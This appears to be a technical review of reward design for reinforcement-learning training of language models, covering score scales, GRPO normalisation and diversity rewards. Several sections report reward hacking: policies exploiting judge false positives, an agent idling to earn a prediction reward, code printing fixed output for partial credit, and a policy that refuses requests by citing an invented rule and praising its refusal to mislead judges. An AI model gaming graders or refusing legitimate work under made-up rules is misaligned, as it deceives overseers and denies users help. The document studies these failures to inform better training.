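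The program can get the earlier kind of noise from the judge by drawing each score at random from the judge's probabilities instead of always taking the most likely number. Over many draws, an answer's average score would approach its expected score. This recovers lost detail only if the judge's probabilities reflect quality. Landesberg checked GPT-5's probabilities in direct comparisons and found that they often did not.

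## A four-point scale that trained better than a ten-point one

Garg and Venkatesh (2025), at the chip maker Cerebras, found that a four-point scale trained a better policy than a ten-point one. They added this comparison to *The Peril of Preference* when they revised the paper in 2026. If ties were the main harm that coarse scores do, the scale with more levels should have trained the better policy.

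In this experiment, the policy is Qwen3-8B, which reads a programming problem and two candidate solutions, reasons step by step, and rates how likely each solution is to be correct. A program has already run both solutions against test cases, so the right verdict is known. The reward depends on the difference between the two ratings. On the four-point scale, the possible ratings are −2, −1, 1 and 2. If the policy gives the correct solution 2 and the incorrect one −1, it earns 1. Reversing these ratings earns −2. A milder mistake, such as giving the correct solution −1 and the incorrect one 1, earns −1. No LLM judge scores the policy, so the experiment tests the effect of finer grading without a judge's errors.

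The researchers trained on 4,890 examples in groups of eight, with no KL penalty, and discarded tied groups. They compared the four-point scale with whole-number ratings from 0 to 10.

| Scale | Programming, average of 16 samples | Programming, pass@16 | Out-of-domain, average of 16 samples | Out-of-domain, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 37% | 85% | 50% | 82% |
| Four points | 56% | 83% | 53% | 82% |

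On programming, average accuracy rose while pass@16 fell by two points. This pattern can mean that a policy has lost some of its rarer successes, but the fall is too small to show that. It amounts to about four of the 196 pairs of solutions in the validation set and is less than the standard error of 2.6 points.

Pass@16 is also a poor measure of diversity when the policy is choosing between two solutions. A policy that guessed at random would average 50% accuracy and almost always be right at least once in 16 attempts. The gap between pass@16 and average accuracy mainly shows how often the policy gives conflicting verdicts on the same pair. The gap shrank from 48 points to 27, which is an improvement when one verdict is right and the other wrong.

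The size of the gain is harder to interpret. An average of 37% is worse than coin tossing, so the scoring probably either counts equal ratings as wrong or requires more than the right order. If each policy was tested on its own scale, some of the gain may come from the test rather than from better training.

Garg and Venkatesh attribute the four-point scale's better result to a stronger learning signal, because small partial credits can leave advantages close to zero. But they used their own variant of GRPO, whose published algorithm doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Ordinary GRPO would have enlarged those small advantages, so the result may not hold there.

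### Reinforcing an answer for being less wrong

The variant, correctness relative policy optimisation (CoRPO), addresses another problem with graded rewards, which is that they can reinforce wrong answers. In one example, the policy preferred the incorrect solution and earned −1, but the mean reward in its group was −1.125. Subtracting the mean gave this mistake an advantage of +0.125, so training made it more likely.

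Seven rewards of −1 and one of −2 would produce that mean. After GRPO's division, the seven lesser mistakes would each get +0.38 and the worst would get −2.65. These advantages are the same sizes as those in a group with seven 7s and one 8, but with opposite signs. If every wrong verdict earned 0 and every right one earned 1, no wrong verdict could score above the mean. In a batch of 64 groups from early in GRPO training, Garg and Venkatesh found that 18% of all answers were wrong but had positive advantages.

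CoRPO prevents this by putting a floor under the baseline:

baseline = max(lowest reward that counts as correct, group mean)

With the floor at 0, the mistake in the example gets an advantage of −1. Once the group mean rises above the floor, the mean becomes the baseline again, so training still favours the best of the policy's correct answers.

The floor changes less than these signs suggest. Suppose a policy gives a bad answer (reward −2) 33% of the time, a less bad one (−1) 66% of the time and a correct one (+1) 1% of the time. In the softmax calculation from the three-answer case, the average pushes on their logits are −0.23, +0.20 and +0.02. These averages are the same for any constant baseline, including 0, because penalising one answer also raises the others. The less bad answer still gains about nine times as much as the correct one. The floor can matter only through details of real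 training, such as the size of the steps, the division, and groups whose mean lies above the floor. For example, a finite step that penalises every answer in a group moves the policy towards answers outside that group.

CoRPO's results are mixed. With 0-to-10 ratings, its pass@16 on programming was 83.2% when only the first solution was correct, against GRPO's 87.1%, and both scored 86.3% when only the second was correct. CoRPO did better on pairs where both solutions were wrong (56.0% against 50.0%) or both were right (95.8% against 89.6%), but each gain amounts to about three pairs. With the four-point scale, it learned hard programming problems more slowly than GRPO and finished about level, at 80.9% against 81.7%. On hard mathematics problems, which neither policy had trained on, it finished slightly ahead, at 81.2% against 78.8%.

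Garg and Venkatesh also measured how much training raised the probability of correct answers that were initially common and of those that were initially rare. GRPO increasingly favoured the common ones, which is the rank bias that He and colleagues found in theorem proving, while CoRPO raised the probability of all correct answers about equally. This result is more relevant to exploration than the small change in pass@16, but it concerns the baseline, not the number of levels in the scale.

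### A tiny reward with a large effect

Finer rewards did much more damage in an experiment from Wang's *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026). Wang used GRPO to train agents on household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based game. Success earned 10 points and failure 0, so a group of failures provided almost no guidance. Wang added a second reward for predicting what the agent would observe next. A program checked each prediction, and each step earned 0.1 times the change in accuracy since the previous step. These rewards add up to at most 0.1 over a whole game.

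The agent's success rate ended at 1.0% with the added reward and 49.5% without it. The agent learned to predict its observations perfectly by staying in predictable situations until the game's 50 steps ran out. The title refers to an old puzzle about why a creature that tries to avoid surprises doesn't stay in a dark room.

When every attempt in a group fails, standardisation removes the task rewards and cancels the prediction reward's weight, just as it cancelled the factor of one tenth in ARBOR. Reducing the weight from 0.1 to 0.03 or 0.01 left the success rate at 0% or 1%. Wang's software also standardised individual steps in pools of up to 200, so some advantages reached between 5 and 9. As the agent failed more often, more groups contained only failures, and the prediction reward controlled more of the training.

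| Training of Qwen3-4B | Success rate late in training |
|---|---|
| Task reward only | 49.5% |
| Prediction reward added | 1.0% |
| Prediction reward added, groups of failures dropped | 39.6% |
| Prediction reward added, no division by the standard deviation | 51.6% |
| Task reward only, no division | 52.6% |
| Random reward of similar variance added | 23.4% |

Removing the division prevented the collapse, but the prediction reward still brought no benefit. The random reward halved the success rate without driving it to zero, so the full collapse apparently required a reward the agent could learn to earn. The drop is also evidence against adding noise to break ties, at least in long tasks with rare successes. Most rows come from a single run, but the collapse also occurred with models of 1.7 and 8 billion parameters and in a simulated online shop.

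Amplifying a small reward isn't always harmful. Every run in the table also had a small penalty for invalid actions. Dividing by the standard deviation enlarged that penalty too, but the policy whose only other reward was the task reward still learned. In simulated control tasks with continuous rewards, *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) found that this division changed the average score by no more than 0.003 in all but one setting. Wang's reward was harmful because the agent could earn it without making progress on the task.

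### Partial credit for programs

In code generation, a program can receive a coarse reward, which is 1 only if it passes every test, or a fine one, which is the share of tests it passes. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two using both GRPO and RLOO, with 16 answers per problem, no KL penalty and 768 training steps. The table counts a problem as solved only if a program passes every test.

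| Policy and method | pass@1, all-tests reward | pass@1, share-of-tests reward | pass@16, all-tests reward | pass@16, share-of-tests reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

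In every row, the fine reward gave similar or lower pass@1 than the coarse reward, and pass@16 was about two points lower. If coarse rewards generally narrowed a policy more than fine ones, pass@16 should have been higher with the fine reward. The evidence is modest, because two points is about eight of the 403 test problems and all the policies were tested on the same problems.

Among the groups with any difference in reward, 77.5% had at least three distinct values, so a shortage of levels can't explain the result. Li and colleagues argue that the share of tests passed is a poor guide to how close a program is to being correct. A crude brute-force program can pass many tests, while a program with the right method and one small error may pass few. When no program in a group passes every test, the updates from partly successful programs also tend to point in different directions and cancel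 out.

A policy can also learn to collect partial credit without trying to solve the problem. *Agnostics* (2025) describes giving Qwen3-4B a reward of 0.2 for a program that ran without errors but produced the wrong output. The policy began writing programs that printed a fixed string such as "0" whatever the problem was, and it solved fewer problems than a model trained without partial credit.

### Fact-checking with two levels or eleven

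In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B to state fewer falsehoods. An LLM judge, Qwen3-32B, compared each answer with documents retrieved from the web and gave a reward of 1 if it found no contradiction and 0 otherwise. The researchers compared this reward with two finer ones, a general quality rating from 0 to 10 and VeriScore, which measures the share of an answer's claims that the documents support.

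| Reward | False claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval (chat quality) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| Quality rating, 0 to 10 | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| Any contradiction, 0 or 1 | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

The two-level reward reduced errors most and nearly preserved chat quality. However, the rewards also measure different things. A general quality rating may depend little on accuracy, and adding true but irrelevant claims can raise an answer's VeriScore.

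Two further tests separate the effect of the scale from the effect of what the reward measures. When the same judge rated factual accuracy from 0 to 10, the policy learned to exploit the judge's preference for certain styles, which supports using a coarser scale. But chat quality still suffered when Chen and colleagues turned VeriScore into a two-level reward with a threshold of 0.5, so a coarse scale alone was not enough.

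The two-level reward also had a weakness, because an answer that says very little contains nothing to contradict. With a weak KL penalty, the policy wrote answers that were too short. Tripling β to 0.003 corrected this. In short-answer tests, the successful policy often replied "I don't know", which earns full marks under this reward. It did so on 55% of questions in one set.

Finer scores from a judge often helped in an earlier study, *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025). The judge saw an expert's reference answer and decided whether the policy's answer matched it. The reward was either the judge's yes-or-no verdict or the probability it assigned to "yes". The study compared the two rewards six times, training Qwen2.5-7B with three relatives of GRPO and two judges. On university questions from many subjects, the probability reward did better in four comparisons, by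 1.9 to 3.9 percentage points, and worse in two, by 0.1 and 1.5. On mathematics, where matching answers is easier, the results differed by less than a point.

Su and colleagues made the same comparison with simple rules instead of a judge. The coarse rule checked whether the policy's answer contained the reference answer, and the fine one measured how many words the two shared. The fine rule lowered accuracy by 10 to 16 points on mathematics and by 4 to 10 on the other subjects, perhaps because extra words reduced the scores of correct answers. The judge's probability was also a fine score, but it reflected doubt about correctness, whereas word overlap partly reflected length and phrasing.

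### When a coarse reward protects the policy

The number of levels often makes little difference. *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations* (2025) trained a model to locate items on a screen using rewards with two, four, six and eight levels, and the average scores were 65.1%, 65.2%, 65.2% and 64.8%. *R3S* (2026) found 47.4% with a two-level reward for translations and 46.8% with three levels. In *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), which used PPO, the score was 48.2% with a graded reward and 48.0% with a right-or-wrong one.

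A coarse reward protects the policy when the score differences it removes have little to do with quality. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of naming a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. One reward model scored Novak Djokovic at −1.3 and Robert Farah at −19.3, although both won titles that year. GRPO would consistently teach a policy to prefer Djokovic, because the difference comes from the reward model's learned preferences, not random noise.

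Rounding removes such a preference if the errors are small enough. Suppose good answers deserve 2 and poor ones 1, and a preference for certain styles shifts each score by up to 0.4. Good answers then score between 1.6 and 2.4 and poor ones between 0.6 and 1.4, so a threshold at 1.5 separates them whatever their style. If style can shift a score by 0.6, the ranges overlap and no threshold works for every answer. This happens in the Wimbledon example, where the reward model gave Jack Sock, who won nothing that year, −18.8, so any threshold that accepts Farah also accepts Sock.

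Viswanathan and colleagues estimate where to divide the scores by running the reward model repeatedly with random parts of its network switched off. They then group answers according to how much the scores vary. On tests of mathematics and instruction following, policies trained on the grouped scores were never significantly worse than those trained on the original scores, and often much better. *Echo-N1* (2025) reports a similar benefit from two-level rewards, which delayed reward hacking when training a model for empathetic conversation.

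Agreement with humans can also show which levels to merge. The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes a judge that could mark each rubric criterion as fully, partly or not satisfied. Strong models agreed least with one another and with human experts about "partly satisfied", so the developers rewarded only full satisfaction. Merging levels makes sense when a judge can't apply them reliably. A capable judge may manage finer levels, which fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that 0-to-10 ratings helped mainly with the stronger of their two judges.

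Coarse rewards also need a policy that already succeeds some of the time, because otherwise every attempt in a group fails and gets the same score. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, therefore recommends graded rewards for hard problems, but warns that policies can game them if they only loosely track the goal. In *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair* (2026), a repair that ran but was incomplete earned 0.5. Without that middle level, the share of repairs that compiled fell from 87.8% to 84.3%.

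A developer can use a fine reward while successes are rare and a coarse one afterwards. For the first 256 steps of one run, Li and colleagues rewarded the share of tests passed, then rewarded only complete success for the remaining 512. The policy reached 40.6% at pass@1 and 57.8% at pass@16, almost the same as with the coarse reward throughout. The fine reward sped up that policy's early learning but was not necessary for its final result.

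## Policies that settle on an answer the judge wrongly accepts

Coarse and fine rewards can both narrow the range of answers a policy produces if the judge reliably gives high marks to one kind of poor answer. Some judges accept a lone punctuation mark, or a bare assertion that the answer is right, as a correct solution to a mathematics problem. Such a mistake is called a false positive, and a judge's false-positive rate for one kind of poor answer is the share of problems on which it accepts that kind of answer. If the policy ever produces such an answer, GRPO reinforces it like any other high-scoring answer, and the policy may end up producing little else.

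The loss of variety is obvious in the most extreme cases. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty graders, describes a policy that gave one short opening phrase in place of an answer 94% of the time. In another experiment, 5 of 10 runs collapsed, mostly onto empty answers. Gupta and Joshi conclude that how often an error occurs matters less than whether the policy can learn to trigger it.

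### Predicting which flaw a policy will exploit

A judge may have several such flaws. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predict which one a policy will exploit first from two measurements made before training. One is the policy's propensity, or how often it already produces the pattern. The other is the judge's false-positive rate for that pattern. Multiplying them by the number of answers per training step gives the pattern's exposure, which is the number of rewarded answers of that kind to expect per step:

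exposure = answers per step × propensity × false-positive rate

In one run with 256 answers per step, the policy made false claims of authority in 2.1% of its answers, and the judge accepted 61% of these, for an exposure of 3.3 accepted answers per step. The judge accepted 90% of empty explanations, but the policy gave them in only 0.6% of its answers, so their exposure was about 1.4. The policy exploited false claims of authority first, by step 60.

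The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems for 300 steps, with eight sampled answers per problem and no KL penalty. A judge compared each answer with a reference answer and gave a reward of 1 or 0. A separate rule-based checker, which did not affect training, recorded whether each answer was correct.

The original policy produced the study's 14 families of patterns only 19 times in 174,760 answers. Lyu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the policy before GRPO on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of them with the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and the researchers rotated these shares across three versions of the policy. The policy's propensity to produce a pattern therefore varied between versions, while each judge's false-positive rates stayed the same.

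The 36 main runs used seven judges and included three controls with nothing planted. The researchers counted a pattern as exploited when wrong answers of that kind, accepted by the judge, had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive tests. This happened in 12 of the main runs and in all ten follow-up runs. The table shows how often each measure identified the pattern the policy exploited first.

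| Runs with exploitation | Exposure | False-positive rate alone | Propensity alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main runs | 12 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| One pattern blocked by a rule | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Only two patterns planted | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

The runs in the second row imitate a developer who finds a flaw and patches it. In two of them, the researchers blocked the pattern the judge accepted most often, and the policy still exploited the same pattern as it had without the patch. In the other two, they blocked the pattern the policy had exploited in the original run, and the policy moved to a different one only 10 or 20 steps later than in that run.

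For the last row, the planted patterns made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. Lyu and colleagues chose each pair so that exposure pointed to one pattern and either the false-positive rate or the propensity pointed to the other. In both sets of follow-up runs, they recorded their predictions before training.

The follow-up runs make the false-positive rate look like a worse predictor of exploitation than it is, because the researchers chose most of those runs for having a false-positive rate and exposure that disagreed. In 24 of the main runs, an exploited pattern had a higher false-positive rate than an unexploited one in about 94% of comparisons, and a higher exposure in about 97%. Exposure is mainly better for predicting which pattern a policy will exploit when the judge often accepts several.

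A judge's overall accuracy was a poor predictor of whether policies would exploit it. One judge had a balanced accuracy of 97.9% on the policy's own answers, but policies exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. The model it was built from was less accurate, at 93.3%, but policies exploited it in only one of three such runs.

The evidence comes from a single small policy with planted habits, and exposure can rank only flaws that someone has already listed. Newer judges also differ widely in what they accept. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted a single stray symbol on 85% of the problems, whereas Qwen3.8-27B accepted each of the 14 patterns on at most 1.5%.

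### Why hard prompts favour a shortcut

In the main runs, exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which the original policy had solved in one or two of eight attempts, and not on easy problems, which it had solved in five to seven.

If the judge accepts a share q of the answers in a group of eight, each accepted answer gets an advantage of

√( 7(1 − q) / 8q )

in software that divides by seven when it computes the standard deviation. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of the answers to hard problems and nearly two-thirds of those to easy ones. An accepted shortcut therefore earned about 1.9 on a hard problem and 0.7 on an easy one. Most of this gap comes from subtracting the group mean. Without the division by the standard deviation, the advantages would be about 0.8 and 0.35.

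The judge also rejects the shortcut some of the time, which lowers the shortcut's average advantage. Suppose the judge accepts the shortcut on 60% of problems. In hard groups where it accepts 20% of all answers, the shortcut's average advantage is about (0.6 − 0.2) / 0.4, or +1.0, because honest attempts rarely succeed. In easy groups where it accepts 65%, honest attempts do slightly better than the shortcut, so the shortcut's average advantage is about −0.1 and training makes the shortcut rarer.

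This also helps explain the one wrong prediction in the table. The judge accepted the predicted pattern 30% of the time, hardly more than the 26% for the policy's ordinary answers, so the pattern did not spread. However, the hard and easy problems came partly from different collections, so difficulty may not be the only reason for the contrast. If difficulty is the main reason, a developer who switches to harder prompts to avoid ties at the top of the scale also makes the judge's flaws more rewarding to exploit.

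### Judges that reason before they score

Open-ended requests have no answer key for identifying a judge's false positives. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a stronger judge in place of an answer key. This judge, gpt-oss-120b, rated answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its ratings. Some of these smaller judges gave a score immediately. Others reasoned first, and were trained on the stronger judge's written reasoning and then with reinforcement learning. The smaller judges then supplied the rewards for training three policies with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps.

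The researchers tested non-reasoning judges with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Given enough training, most policies reached the top score of 9 from the judge that trained them. But by the end, gpt-oss-120b's ratings of every policy had fallen well below their peak. Larger judges raised the peak and delayed the fall, but did not prevent it. A KL penalty did not prevent it either. When the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B with the largest non-reasoning judge, the decline was similar for every penalty weight β they tried, from 0.001 to 0.1.

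For policies trained with reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, gpt-oss-120b's ratings kept rising, slowly at first and then quickly after 700 to 1,000 steps. But the Llama policy trained with the smaller judge had learned to mislead both that judge and gpt-oss-120b. It declined the request, cited an invented rule that forbade it, and then praised its own refusal. Liu and colleagues found the same strategy throughout the 100 or so outputs they inspected. Rewriting gpt-oss-120b's instructions to warn against it did not help.

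The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge for the public benchmark Arena-Hard-V2. The policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, close to the 92.4% of OpenAI's much stronger o3, but only 39.1% on difficult technical prompts. Another Llama policy, trained on a reasoning judge's pairwise comparisons, learned a similar deception and scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the technical prompts. A policy can therefore learn to mislead a strong judge by training with a smaller judge that imitates it, so the rising ratings aren't evidence that reasoning judges produce better answers.

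The smaller judges' agreement with gpt-oss-120b on a fixed set of answers did not predict which of them would produce highly rated policies. In this table, 100 means perfect agreement.

| Judge used in training | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-120b's ratings late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Fell |
| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Fell |
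| 4B, reasoning learned from gpt-oss-120b | 85.9 | Rose |
| 8B, reasoning learned from gpt-oss-120b | 89.3 | Rose |

The amount of reasoning the judge wrote also mattered. Policies exploited an 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote about 43 tokens of reasoning more severely than one that wrote about 200. Policies trained with either judge were rated lower than those trained with a judge that wrote nearly 1,000 tokens.

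Coarse scores did not cause these failures. The reward was the judge's expected score, which seldom ties.

### When a noisy judge slows learning and when it reverses it

Not every error leads to exploitation. *Rate or Fate?* derives a threshold for random errors from J, which is 1 minus the grader's two error rates. If p is the probability that the policy gives a bad answer, then under GRPO without a KL penalty p changes at the rate

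−η · (J / σ) · [p(1 − p)]² · C

where η is the learning rate, σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and C is a positive factor that depends on how concentrated the good and bad answers are. Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction. If J is positive, bad answers die out, more slowly the smaller J is. At zero, the policy drifts without a consistent direction, and below zero the bad answers take over. (Even with a perfect grader, the same model predicts that one good answer will crowd out the others, as in the three-answer case.)

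To test the threshold, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs and flipped the test results at random. Before this training, the model solved 12.8% of the problems on its first attempt.

| Bad programs accepted | Good programs rejected | J | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
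| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

Training stopped after 1,410 steps, so the experiment doesn't show whether the noisy runs with a positive J would eventually have caught up with the clean run. The theory predicts that they wouldn't if training includes a KL penalty, because the policy settles where the penalty balances the reward, and that point depends on J.

The theory applies less well when a judge always accepts one kind of bad answer, because the policy can raise the judge's error rate by giving that kind more often. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of good answers and 5% of bad ones, so that J is 0.90, and the accepted bad answers all follow one pattern, which the judge never rejects. If the policy learns to make all its bad answers follow that pattern, the judge accepts 100% of them and J falls to −0.05. *Rate or Fate?* allows for error rates that change over time,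 but its experiments held them fixed.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested errors that a policy can learn to trigger. They trained models on decimal arithmetic with an exact checker that they had altered to make errors. Moderate random errors mostly delayed learning. When the checker accepted any answer that contained a certain polite word, the model learned to include the word but still did most of the arithmetic correctly. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy levelled off at 64%, compared with 86% under an exact checker. When the word was the name of a programming language, the model learned to write code with made-up output, and accuracy fell to 0.6%.

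The researchers attribute the difference to the kind of answers the word usually appeared in before training. If answers containing the word are already common and tend to be wrong, rewarding the word teaches the policy to make more of those mistakes.

### When nearly every answer passes

In another version of the arithmetic experiment, the checker accepted any result close enough to the right one. By about step 50, it was accepting nearly all the model's wrong answers. The model then stopped improving, well short of what it achieved with an exact checker. This is direct evidence that a policy can stall because nearly all its answers pass, although the checker was artificial and the researchers didn't measure how varied the answers were.

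*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports a more severe case. During GRPO training, the share of answers that the grader accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. If every prompt had the same acceptance rate and the answers passed or failed independently, the share of groups of eight with tied scores would have risen from about 5% to 95%. When the grader accepts all eight answers in a group but only one is correct, the reward does not favour the correct answer over the others. The study doesn't test whether the policy would have recovered under a grader that could tell the answers apart.

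With finely graded scores, a policy can become just as narrow without any ties. Suppose seven outputs use the same trick and score from 8.90 to 8.96 in steps of 0.01, while an honest answer scores 8.2. The honest answer gets an advantage of about −2.64, so training makes honest answers rarer. Once all eight outputs use the trick, GRPO magnifies the 0.01-point gaps between them, and the policy learns to perform the trick slightly better. A developer who tracked only the average score and the share of ties would see what looked like steady progress.

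Something like this may have happened under the reasoning judges, but Liu and colleagues don't report tied scores or any measure of variety. The only evidence that the policy had narrowed is the outputs they inspected. Each refusal mentioned the details of the user's request, so the refusals might have scored as varied on a measure based on wording.

The judge used in training can also underestimate how much variety a policy has lost. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026), a judge rewarded a policy for using different approaches to mathematics problems. During one training run, variety fell by 18% according to that judge, but by 38% according to a judge that was not used in training.

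A policy can leave a shortcut only if it still samples something that the judge rewards more often. Once one shortcut fills most of a group, the group's mean reward approaches that shortcut's acceptance rate, so only answers with a higher acceptance rate become more likely. In six of the runs by Lyu and colleagues, the first pattern was followed by a second that the judge accepted more often. In another run, the judge would have accepted the second pattern more often, but the policy had stopped producing it, and the first stayed dominant.

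The same condition presumably applies to correct answers. If the judge accepts the shortcut only 60% of the time, correct answers can still become more common, as long as the policy produces them often enough. If the judge always accepts the shortcut, correct answers cannot receive a higher reward than the shortcut does.

Occasionally using a better grader can restore the missing signal. When Egashira and colleagues used the exact checker on every tenth step, the models that had stalled mostly recovered, though more slowly than with exact checking throughout. In the settings where the flaw had caused a collapse, they had to use the exact checker on every second step to avoid one. In most cases the models kept producing the pattern that triggered the flaw, but learned to combine it with correct arithmetic.

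## Rewarding answers for being different

A developer who wants varied answers can reward variety directly, by comparing the answers in a group and giving a higher reward to those that are unlike the rest. Answers that the judge scored the same can then receive different rewards.

Suppose a judge gives each of eight stories a 7. Six are near-copies of one story, and the other two differ from it and from each other. If the judge's scores are the only rewards, every advantage is zero. Suppose the program also measures each story's difference as the share of the other seven that are distinct from it, which is 2/7 for a near-copy and 1 for each of the two distinct stories. Multiplying by the judge's 7 gives rewards of 2 and 7. GRPO then subtracts the mean of 3.25 and divides by the standard deviation, which gives each near-copy an advantage of −0.58 and each distinct story +1.73.

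This kind of reward counteracts the narrowing in the three-answer case, where A pulled ahead of B because the policy sampled A more often. Common answers now get a lower reward, but this only helps if the policy still produces the rarer ones. If all eight stories are near-copies, each has a difference of zero and the group ties again.

### Picking evenly from a list

The simplest version suits questions with a known list of equally good answers. At Amazon in 2025, Anschel, Shoshan and colleagues, in *Group-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, used it to teach models to pick evenly from a list. They call the method group-aware policy optimisation (GAPO). A valid answer i earns

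r_i = 1 − (f_i − 1/L)

where L is the number of items on the list and f_i is the share of the group's valid answers that chose the same item. An answer that isn't on the list earns −1. The rest of GRPO stays the same.

In the three-answer case, if C disappears and A and B keep their original ratio, the policy ends near 83% A and 17% B. With large groups, GAPO's formula would then give A a reward of about 0.67 and B about 1.33, so training would move the policy towards B until the two were equally likely.

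Anschel and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on lists of items such as animals, emotions and numbers, using a group size of 32 and no KL penalty. They then asked each model to pick one item from each of ten new eight-item lists, 100 times per list. They measured how unevenly the models picked using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when a model picks every item equally often and about 0.50 when it always picks the same one. The divergence fell from 0.31 to 0.09 for the smaller model and from 0.43 to 0.06 for the larger one.

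The effect carried over to open questions with no list to pick from, such as naming a city or a celebrity. In 500 attempts at each question, the larger model gave an average of 147 different answers, up from 24, and the smaller one gave 112, up from 29. Using supervised training on every item of each list instead also made the smaller model's picks from a list more even, but the model then gave only 3 different answers to the open questions.

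The researchers also gave the larger model eight short writing tasks. They measured variety in meaning by embedding distance, which uses another network to turn each text into a list of numbers and then compares the lists. The average distance between outputs rose from 0.20 to 0.41, and a measure of variety in wording rose from 0.54 to 0.82. In a published sample of ten jokes from each model, the original model told the same joke about atoms ten times, and the trained model told it five times.

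The researchers checked for lost quality with standard tests of mathematics, programming and knowledge. A strict score on GSM8K fell from 83.5% to 77.2%, while a more lenient score on the same problems rose from 86.5% to 90.5%. The model apparently solved at least as many problems but followed the required format less closely. The other scores rose or fell by less than 2.5 points. Nobody rated the jokes or stories, so the effect on writing quality is unknown.

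### Multiplying quality by difference

Open-ended requests have no list of valid answers, so the program needs a quality score and a way to tell whether two answers are really different. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, by Li and colleagues, proposes a method called DARLING that takes quality from a trained reward model and judges difference with a small classifier. The classifier was trained on 1,000 pairs of answers that people had labelled as equivalent or not, and it classified 78 of 100 new pairs correctly. The program groups equivalent answers into clusters. As in the story example, an answer's difference is the share of the other answers that fall outside its cluster.

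DARLING multiplies the two scores. If it added them, the one with the larger spread would dominate, and a developer would have to tune the weights. When the researchers put both on the same scale and added them, the results were nearly as good, so multiplication is mainly a convenience.

They trained Llama-3.1-8B on 10,000 chat prompts, with eight answers per prompt. GPT-4o judged the two quality tests in this table, and the count of distinct answers comes from NoveltyBench.

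| Training | AlpacaEval win rate | Arena-Hard, creative writing | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9% | 7.1% | 5.28 |
| GRPO | 48.7% | 61.1% | 2.08 |
| GRPO, no division by the standard deviation | 52.6% | 68.1% | 2.28 |
| Quality times difference, with the division | 51.6% | 69.7% | 3.35 |
| Quality plus difference | 53.2% | 69.2% | 5.23 |
| DARLING (quality times difference, no division) | 55.2% | 68.8% | 5.49 |

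DARLING beat plain GRPO on both quality and variety, but it also drops the division. That change alone accounts for more than half of the gain on AlpacaEval and nearly all of the gain on Arena-Hard. It adds little variety, so most of the rise in distinct answers comes from the difference reward. With Llama-3.3-70B, DARLING raised the count to 4.26, whereas GRPO had lowered it. The only sign that DARLING made the smaller model worse than GRPO did was on Arena-Hard's difficult technical prompts, where DARLING scored 31.1% and GRPO 33.9%, a gap within the margins of error.

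The count of distinct answers somewhat favours DARLING, because its classifier learned from the same human labels as the one NoveltyBench uses for counting. The policy therefore trained on something very close to the test. The mathematics results are more independent, because a program checks the answers. Compared with GRPO, DARLING raised pass@1 by 3.5 points and pass@128 by 7.6 points for a 4-billion-parameter model. For a 14-billion-parameter model, the gains were 1.9 and 10.2 points.

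### What counts as different

How well a difference reward works depends on how it measures difference. When Li and colleagues replaced the classifier with a count of four-word sequences that appear in no other answer, the policy for mathematics learned to switch languages or comment on how hard the problem was. Its pass@1 fell slightly below that of plain GRPO.

*Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* compared common measures of difference with human judgements. For 80 pairs of correct solutions to mathematics problems, people decided whether both solutions used the same approach. Word overlap and embedding distance often did not match their judgements. Correct solutions to the same problem share much of their text whatever the method, and a reworded solution could be further from the original than a solution that used a different method. Most of the measures could distinguish a set with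 one approach from a set with two, but they were much worse at distinguishing two approaches from three.

Training on such measures can therefore produce the wrong kind of variety. One method rewarded differences in wording, and 81% of the variety it added during training was between solutions that used the same approach.

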